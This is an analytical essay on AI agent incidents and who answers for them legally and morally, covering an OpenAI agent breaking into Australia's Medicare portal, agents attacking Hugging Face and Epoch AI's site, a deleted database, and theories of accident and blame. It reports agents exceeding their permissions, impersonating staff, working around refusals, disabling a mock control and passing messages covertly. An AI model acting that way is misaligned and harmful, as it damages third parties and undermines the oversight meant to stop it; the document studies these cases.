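On the first day, Epoch noticed the visitors and set up a decoy and a hotline through which agents could write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests at the decoy, more than three a second, and 487 messages. Some of the messages claimed to come from real Epoch employees, and others from engineers or auditors who needed the data. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents at 80, perhaps because it counts more than one round.)

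The agents' inclination seems to have changed little as the company closed one route after another. They kept trying, and they built a message board out of a shared store of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had done. But the blocks reduced what they could reach. On the first day they could bombard a working website, whereas after the blocks one of them got only pages anyone could read. In the isolated runs, the control they switched off was a fake, so they reached nobody.

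The agents' removal of the mock control is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a barrier, but it comes from only three runs. The agents succeeded in all three, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent. The result also shows that the agents were willing to remove a barrier, but not that they could get past a good one, because the researchers had made this control for them to find.

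The experiment has large gaps as a comparison of causes. Its rounds were not a controlled series, because each new block was a response to what the agents had just done. More importantly, no published round seems to have left out the order never to give up. With permission to give up, Trajectory Labs' agents might have stopped, as Anthropic's research model did in its replays, which would mean that most of the trouble came from one line in the prompt. Or they might have attacked the site anyway, as some of AISI's agents acted out of bounds without any such order. A second group of agents with the same task and permission to answer "these problems do not exist" would have given strong evidence about which explanation was right.

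IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, a Chinese report that quotes the company's post, says that nobody told the agents to attack a website or pose as employees. A human assistant told to "never give up" would still not normally impersonate a stranger's staff, and the agents could have kept searching forever by lawful means, so a good part of the behaviour came from the model. But the combination of an unreachable goal and a ban on stopping also occurs outside laboratories. Programmers create it by accident when they tell a coding agent to continue until every test passes and one of the tests is broken.

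Trajectory Labs accepted much of the blame. It admitted that it had run the experiment without the consent of the organisation whose site the agents attacked, and that it had relied on the model's built-in safeguards without adding any of its own. Those safeguards were a poor barrier for an experiment meant to test whether the model would misbehave. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. The company now advises other researchers to run such tests in fully isolated sandboxes, even if the model is already on public sale and the task has nothing to do with hacking. Its own isolated runs support this advice, because they showed what the agents would do and sent no requests to Epoch.

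## Who answers for the harm in law

A court cannot order a language model to pay for a deleted database. A model is not a legal person, so it owns nothing and owes nobody a duty, and every judgment has to name a person or a company. If PocketOS had lost its data for good and sued, the court would have had to decide whether Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or PocketOS itself should bear the loss, even after finding that the model deleted the data.

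### The chatbot that promised a refund

Lawyers often begin with *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for its reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The site's chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after the trip. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that stated the policy correctly.

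Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

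The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Companies are normally liable for what their employees tell customers at work, so the airline could have faced the same claim if a clerk had given the same wrong advice.

Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss, so the ruling does not make a company liable for every mistake its chatbot makes. Rivers found Air Canada careless because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

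Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, decided the Air Canada case. Air Canada also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the case offers little guidance on how much care a company should take with a language model. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A shop whose agent wrongly promises a customer a refund is in much the same position as Air Canada. If the agent instead sends 5,000 euros to a stranger, the problem is no longer misleading information, but the shop would have just as much trouble arguing that the agent was a separate party.

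### The defence that California removed

A California statute bars a version of Air Canada's argument. Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. That defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

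The three verbs cover most of the companies in a typical agent accident. Anthropic develops a model, another company may adapt it, and a shop uses it. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence to include systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which describes a tool call well. Nothing in the wording limits the rule to chatbots, although the bill's author, Maggy Krell, had chatbot harms in mind. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she mentions chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

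The statute creates no new liability, so a plaintiff still needs an ordinary claim, such as negligence. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis for the Senate vote starts from the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants keep their other defences and can offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of another person or entity. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

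Suppose the shop were in California and sued the model's developer for the lost 5,000 euros, and no contract barred the claim. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that the shop had given the agent an unlimited key. If a jury put 60 percent of the fault on the shop and 40 percent on the developer, the shop would recover 2,000 euros. The model would get no share of the fault, and its mistake would count only as evidence of carelessness by the developer or the shop.

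A developer who is not allowed to argue that "the model did it by itself" could still bring up the model's autonomy by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, because nobody could have predicted a model would search unrelated files for a key. Judges will have to decide when the second argument just restates the first. The foreseeability argument also gets weaker with every published accident, and a company could have made it more easily in 2023 than after the PocketOS deletion and the attack on Hugging Face.

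The statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but in California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the state is suing over a break-in at a private company. OpenAI could argue that the rule was written for victims who sue for themselves, and California could answer that the attack harmed the public it represents. Even if OpenAI won that point, it would gain little, because its own reports describe what its staff overlooked and what its training rewarded.

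### A defective product in Europe

A claimant in California who relies on negligence has to show that somebody was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, removes that requirement for some kinds of harm. A manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product caused the harm, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

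A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, how it interacts with other products, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. People can surely be expected to give an agent ambiguous requests without having read the manual. A single bad tool call would not automatically prove a defect, since people may not be entitled to expect a model that never makes mistakes. A defect would be easier to prove if an agent deleted files without asking when its advertising promised that it would ask.

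The directive also makes proof easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which might include an agent's session log. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot reduce its liability to the victim on the grounds that a third party contributed to the damage, for example an attacker who exploited a weakness in the product. A supplier whose agent followed a planted instruction too easily could therefore owe the victim full compensation.

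Hardly any of the victims in the accidents so far could use these rules. Only natural persons can claim, for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, and Lemkin's database held business contacts. The directive would cover someone whose agent wiped a folder of family photographs, but not the shop, which is a business and lost only money. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence easier to prove in claims over AI. It could have helped businesses, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

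The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. If a state misses the deadline, claimants would have to sue under the older national law, because EU law does not normally let a person enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret the older law in line with the directive as far as the older law's wording allows.

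### What a vendor's terms can shift

Businesses that cannot use the directive often depend on their contracts. Vendors assign the risk to customers, as Anthropic does when its documentation makes Claude Code users responsible for reviewing commands. Software terms commonly go further by offering the product "as is" and capping damages, and they may require a business customer to reimburse the vendor if an outsider sues over the customer's use. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of 100 dollars and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Under that cap, a customer who paid 20 dollars a month and lost valuable data could recover at most 240 dollars.

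Such terms bind only those who agreed to them. Hugging Face had not accepted OpenAI's terms for the agents that attacked it, and the maintainer Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no contract with AISI or Anthropic covering the test. A vendor and its customer can agree on which of them ultimately pays, but they cannot take away a third party's right to sue.

The law also overrides some terms between the parties. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Many countries also refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers or exclusions for very serious carelessness. A company that relies on its terms must also prove them, as Air Canada found. A duty to review commands means little if the software never displayed them, so Cursor would have trouble blaming Crane for failing to review the request if his agent really was in plan mode.

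### Break-ins that nobody intended

Contract and negligence law deal with money. Computer-crime laws punish the break-in itself, but their main offences usually require a person who meant to do it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. The British Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Australia's Criminal Code contains a similar offence for restricted data.

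These laws work well enough against a criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank. The criminal intends the access, and the agent is a tool, as a script would be. They fit the Hugging Face attack badly. A person who called the access "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead, as one of OpenAI's agents did, would have handed a prosecutor useful evidence. But the agent is not a person the statute can punish, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to enter Hugging Face's systems. (The moral version of this problem, in which nobody seems to deserve the blame for what a machine did, is known as a responsibility gap.)

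Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, only partly closes the gap. The American statute makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only if the access that led to the damage was intentional.

A prosecutor might have more success against a company that knew what its agents would do. Under the Australian code, people intend a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", even if they do not want it. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs. If a company ran it 20 times independently on the real internet, under the same conditions and with the same success rate, the chance of at least one completed attack would be 1 − 0.708^20, or about 99.9 percent. A company that knew this figure would struggle to argue that it did not expect an attack. It is much less certain that a court would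 accept a statistical expectation as intent to enter a particular computer. Before the first accidents, no developer had such a figure.

### The Medicare portal

Australia has had to deal with this gap. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, runs the portal mainly for researchers who need aggregate figures.

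The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around this. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Ministers described the direct effects as minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying that the agent's contacts with three other sites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". His statement is hard to reconcile with the later account of a failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute's site.

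The government contributed to the harm by running an ageing portal with a weakness, and its systems did not detect the intrusion. At the end of September it ordered departments to review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). A more secure portal would have kept the agent out. But a researcher refused by the website would normally have stopped or asked for access, and the research OpenAI had asked for did not require a break-in.

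Most of the public anger was about the delay. The dates below are in Australian eastern time and come mainly from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
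| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

The announcement came 97 days after the break-in, and OpenAI told no one in the Australian government for the first 83. OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in for the first 54 days or so, but its security team had the incident on record for the next 29, which is harder to excuse. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had even met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI's email arrived. The government then failed too, taking nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

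In a September statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend". It thereby accepted that its models took the actions but denied the intent that a prosecutor would need. On 29 September the company apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The inquiry questioned OpenAI in October. That month both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports. Until such a law exists, the article adds, the companies decide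 for themselves whether to disclose break-ins.

### No report, no investigation

Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. In September officials were considering whether to refer the matter to the police, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. But in early November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

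HeadTopics writes that the agent got in "without breaking any current law", but the police said only that nobody had reported a crime. The obvious party to report one was the government, whose own agency was the victim. The intent requirement makes a prosecution look difficult, but no investigator has checked what OpenAI's staff knew in June. By late May one team had seen other agents reach the internet against the rules. That is some evidence of a warning, but it falls well short of showing that anyone expected a research agent to break into a health portal.

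A civil claim would not require proof of intent, but it would not be worth much because damages depend on the loss, and the loss here was small. A company can therefore pay almost nothing for a break-in that does little damage, even if the same behaviour could do serious harm elsewhere.

The government is responding with a new regulator. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies, though it has not published the review. It plans legislation in 2027 that would make AI companies maintain security controls, report incidents quickly and let outsiders evaluate their models, with significant penalties for breaches. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to disclose at once when a model goes rogue. The recommendation, however, is only that the government "consider"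 mandatory reporting with a time limit.

Because penalties could discourage the reports that the government wants, the review suggested protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. A parliamentary committee on AI has since proposed something similar in its final report. Under the committee's proposal, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not use information from certain compulsory disclosures to impose penalties, but could still investigate independently and punish what they found. None of these recommendations has become law yet.

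### An offence of failing to prevent harm

The review also asked officials to consider an offence that would not require proof of intent. A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes this as a world first, though Australia already uses the same method for foreign bribery. Since 2024 an Australian company has been criminally liable if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent that. Prosecutors do not have to prove that its directors wanted the bribe.

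Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun fits a developer that has already seen its agents break into other systems better than one facing a first accident. Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step. For the Medicare agent, a court might ask whether OpenAI monitored the run and whether it had told the agent to stop when a website refused access. A developer that had done both might have a good defence even if the agent broke in.

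Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The proposed offence targets the company, so it might not satisfy him.

The proposed wording also covers only the company that developed the model. In the Services Australia case this makes no difference, because OpenAI both developed the agent and ran it. But Trajectory Labs reportedly used Google's model in its tests on Epoch AI's website. The offence would cover Google and not Trajectory Labs, which designed and ran the experiment. When Australia drafts its law, it could include companies that run agents, as California did with the word "used".

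## AI risk or human error: the arguments

People disagree about what kind of failure the Medicare break-in was, as they do about most of the accidents since 2023. An Australian law holding developers responsible for their models would not settle that disagreement. Some people treat the model as a tool and blame whoever connected it. Others see the danger in what the model tends to do, in the whole system around it, or in how readily people connect models at all.

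### The model as a tool

On the tool view, a company that gives an agent access to a live database cannot blame the agent if it damages the data, just as a worker who saws through a power cable cannot blame the saw. On this view, the company is responsible because it chose both the agent and what the agent could access, and the agent itself has no duties.

The view is also practical, because a company can review an agent's permissions in an afternoon and remove the ones it does not need. Those limits hold whatever text the model produces. Nobody can check a model for carelessness in the same way. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were not solely a failure of AI. Security staff have long dealt with forgotten network connections and users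 who have too many permissions. He writes that agents create the same problem faster and on a larger scale.

The usual rule for assigning responsibility for machines supports the tool view up to a point. Matthias (2004) explains in *The responsibility gap* that the operator is responsible for a machine as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator what the machine will do. If you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because nobody expects a candle to explode.

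A coding agent has no such manual. Its documentation can list the commands it can run, but not which ones it will choose when it gets stuck. Crane knew that an agent could send web requests, but he could not have learned from a manual that it would search unrelated files for a key and use it to delete a volume. His case is closer to that of the exploding candle, although he had left the key where the agent could read it.

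The tool view is also hard to defend as a claim about causes, because the choice of model can affect the outcome even when access is the same. In AISI's simulation, three OpenAI models had the same access and completed attacks at very different rates. Amazon's point that a person with the same access could have done the same damage doesn't explain that difference.

Defenders of the human-error view can answer that choosing a careless model is also a human error. They can then still hold people responsible for the harm, but they must concede that some models are more dangerous than others. They must also assume that customers can find out which ones.

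### What the model tends to do

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Glass, for example, is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. On the second view, a model that tends to use any key it finds is dangerous in much the same sense, even before an accident reveals the danger.

The best argument for this view is that the tendency is present wherever the model is used. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and one in a hundred has left a powerful key where the agent can read it. Each of those 100 companies could move its key, but most don't know they need to. The developer could protect all 100 at once by training the model not to use keys that nobody gave it.

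Critics sometimes reply that a language model has no goals, so talk of its dispositions is science fiction. When the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, criticised the ChatGPT plugins (davidad, 2023), someone answered that the model "is not an agent and has no goals". This person wrote that connecting it to real controls could be dangerous, but only in the way a self-driving car can be. One reply in the thread was that, although the model had no goals of its own, it could fall into simulating something that did.

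A model that tends to work around obstacles can delete a database whether or not it has anything that should be called a goal, so the dispute about goals matters less than it seems to. The comparison with a self-driving car doesn't help the critics much either, because if a car tends to misread crossings, the fault is in the car.

A more serious difficulty is that a model's tendencies depend heavily on its instructions. In Anthropic's replays, a note from the operator was enough to keep Opus 4.7 away from a real company's website, so it would be odd to attribute that result to the model alone. Rankings also change between tests, as they did for Sol and Astra.

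A single score for how dangerous a model is would mislead customers, who need to know how it behaves in the conditions they are likely to create, including careless ones such as a vague prompt, a broken task or a forgotten access key. A developer who tests only tidy conditions learns little about the cases that lead to accidents.

People who focus on the model can make the opposite mistake from Amazon's, as Trajectory Labs did when it relied on the safeguards built into Google's model. Even a well-trained model sometimes makes bad calls, and only the people who run it can limit the damage.

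### Accidents of the whole system

Researchers who study industrial accidents have long distrusted explanations that blame only one faulty part or one careless person. Their standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts.

Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down, as its designers intended. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it, because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than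 a third of the core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on such cases in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that combine two features. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each event quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to step in. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds complexity. He concluded that society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power.

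OpenAI's package server fits Perrow's theory well. Staff set it up to deliver software, and agents used it as a message board and a way to reach the internet. PocketOS fits only half of the theory. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to erase the backups too, which is tight coupling, but the cause was simple, a powerful key in a readable file. Perrow distinguished system accidents from component failures. Railway's 48-hour delay loosened the coupling without adding complexity, so his pessimism about safety devices doesn't apply to every repair.

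Other researchers rejected the idea that such accidents are inevitable. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They attributed this partly to the fact that even junior staff could halt an operation when something looked wrong. At OpenAI on 27 June, investigators who had found the agents' message board advised that the test could continue.

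The psychologist James Reason gave investigators the terms active failure and latent condition. His *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. If three independent defences each stop nine out of ten dangerous actions, one in 1,000 gets through.

This arithmetic is reassuring when dangerous actions are rare slips, but much less so when an agent keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent after 1,000 independent attempts and over 99 percent after 5,000. Real attempts are not independent, and no number of them will succeed if there is no vulnerability to find. But OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, which made their later attempts better than random.

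Reason also argued that managers cannot change human nature, so they should change the conditions in which people work. This advice suits hospitals, where the next nurse will make the same slips as the last one. It applies less well to language models, because developers can retrain them. A company that follows Reason and changes only the conditions in which a model works either misses the chance to improve the model itself or leaves that to its supplier.

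Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a problem of control, and she objects to picturing an accident as a chain of failures. Every system has limits it must stay within and controllers that are supposed to enforce them. A controller can be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator. It gives commands, receives feedback and relies on some picture of the thing it controls. Accidents happen when a controller gives an unsafe command, omits a necessary one, gives one at the wrong time, or stops one too soon or too late. This can happen even when every part works as its designers specified.

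Leveson's account explains OpenAI's restart on 7 July better than a search for a broken part does. The people who repaired the server did not know that agents had been using it to talk to one another, so they treated the problem as a server fault. Leveson would ask why the warning from June had never reached them, and what their managers had done to make sure that such warnings did.

Her method is harder to apply to the agent. In a chemical plant, the controller and the thing it controls are easy to tell apart. An agent controls a database, but the harness and its user must also control the agent. The agent's picture of the situation can also be wrong in ways that are hard to check, as Mythos 5's was.

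Critics of all three theories worry that if the whole system caused the accident, nobody has to answer for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Elish lists it with Nissenbaum's three other barriers to accountability: treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. All four have counterparts in the accidents with agents. Reason, too, later warned that investigators could go too far in searching for remote causes, because almost every organisation has weaknesses, including those that never have an accident.

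The worry is justified when an investigation ends with a phrase such as "a confluence of events", but a good analysis of control names who was supposed to enforce each limit. In aviation, safety investigators work out what happened in order to prevent the next crash, and courts decide separately who was at fault. AI companies have no permanent independent body to investigate incidents. METR examined the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it, and Anthropic is paying for METR's investigation of the Claude incidents.

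### Blame for the nearest person

Elish, an anthropologist, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame protects the machine's reputation in a similar way.

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had switched off the pumps, but the control room had no direct reading of the water level, which they needed to know, and managers had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks.

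Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Elish explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Yet research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly, and that their skills fade when a machine does most of the flying.

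Approval prompts put programmers in a similar position. The product works as designed when the agent asks for permission and the programmer clicks to approve. But if the programmer has already clicked through 200 prompts that day, the approval shows little more than that someone was available to take the blame.

The engineer in the Kiro outage may be a moral crumple zone, since Amazon blamed "user error" and has not said who configured the role. Crane fits the description less well because he had created the token and could have kept it off that machine, though he could not have limited it to managing domains.

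The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows how lasting the effect can be. An experimental Uber car hit her while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The car's software had misclassified her, and the vehicle's own emergency braking was off. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road, but her job required her to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely required her to intervene.

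Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer rather than the technicians. She points out that the public heard of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries were well advanced, and that the technicians could not have known anything was wrong. Something similar happened with Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside researchers published detailed reports, and most of the blame went to the company and its models, not to the junior staff who had handled the alerts.

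Elish's theory of the crumple zone concerns people who take the blame for a machine's failures, but a company can also use a model to deflect blame for its own decisions. When Railway's chief executive wrote of a "rogue customer AI", he drew attention to the model, which could not contest the accusation and had no reputation to lose.

### Blame for nobody

Matthias argued that machines that learn while they operate can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame. He started from the widely accepted condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. Because such a machine changes its own behaviour, neither its maker nor its operator can predict a particular act, so neither has enough control to be justly blamed for it.

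In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the lift properly, and the lift learned this behaviour later from the traffic.

Most language models do not keep learning while in use, because developers fix their internal settings before release. Their behaviour is still hard to predict, since it depends on everything in the prompt. The argument can therefore still be made, but it now rests on this unpredictability rather than on learning.

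Matthias anticipates the objection that a manufacturer can at least know how often its machines go wrong, but rejects it in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. He seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, since we often blame people for risks without requiring them to predict exactly what will go wrong. The owner of a dog that has bitten three visitors cannot say whom it will bite next, but has every reason to shut the gate. After AISI's results, a developer that gave Astra an open connection for a hacking test would be in the same position.

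He also assumes that society cannot do without such machines. This may be true for some uses, but OpenAI could have postponed its test of hacking skills until someone understood the June alert.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, however, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create this gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias's own first example also suggests that a gap can be acceptable. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute delay and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society pays for the vehicle. That seems acceptable because the space agency risked its own property. It would be much less acceptable if the vehicle had crushed someone else's property. Whether a gap is tolerable therefore depends a good deal on who bears the loss, and Hugging Face had not agreed to bear any.

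By 2023 Matthias put more weight on who holds power than on whether a machine's behaviour can be predicted. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". The accidents with agents mostly support this emphasis, because in nearly all of them somebody had the facts and the power to act on them. The most likely case of a real gap is the unknown second flaw in OpenAI's package server, though even there the earlier escape had been a warning.

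### Would anyone have kept the models isolated?

Long before ChatGPT, people who worried about powerful AI debated whether humans could keep one safely in a box, with no connection to the outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, thought they couldn't. In 2002 he played the part of a boxed AI in two text conversations and both times persuaded the other player to let him out. He didn't publish the transcripts. The debate assumed that people would at least try to keep a powerful AI contained.

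The day after OpenAI launched the ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, davidad pointed out that the company had cut its code interpreter off from the internet for safety, while its partnership with Zapier let the same model take "over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar complaint in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*. He thought the restrictions on the interpreter were real as long as nobody used another plugin to get around them.

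Mowshowitz also gave the best argument against his own alarm about plugins. Any developer could already connect GPT-4 to anything through OpenAI's programming interface, so plugins made nothing new possible. He answered that they still added risk because they made connections easy for people who couldn't program, gave companies a reason to build more of them, and encouraged bad habits. OpenAI had also trained the model to use plugins well, which outsiders could not easily do.

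Readers argued about it below the post. One blamed safety researchers, writing that Yudkowsky's side had shown that a box would not hold a superintelligent AI, and that developers had concluded boxes were pointless. The reader wondered whether a strong campaign for isolation might have delayed plugins by a year or two, but admitted that nobody could know. Another objected to dismissing imperfect safeguards, because they could still slow things down or give a warning. A third preferred that the models fail in public now, while the stakes were low, and someone replied by asking how long they would stay low.

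The hope that early failures would be useful has partly come true. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed its deletions, and Australia is writing a law. But these repairs made connected agents safer to use, and hardly anyone disconnected them in response. The argument over whether a perfect box could contain an AI also looks misplaced in hindsight. Irregular's exercises had an open connection for months, and no superhuman persuasion was needed.

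On this fourth view, AI risk includes people's readiness to connect models to tools as well as the models' behaviour. The theory behind it comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts usually divide the risks into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both categories focus on the last step in a long causal chain. They add structural risk, which comes from the incentives and circumstances in which people make choices. For example, some historians think that Europe's railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing generals to mobilise early and all at once, even though nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended.

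The Uber crash is their main example from AI. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors. At the time, the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. A more careful engineer might have helped, but later engineers would have faced the same pressure.

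Companies face similar pressures with agents. Amazon set a weekly target for its developers' use of AI, and Anthropic dropped training tasks that it suspected of making its model lazy. Neither decision was reckless by itself, and a competitor with different staff might well have made either one.

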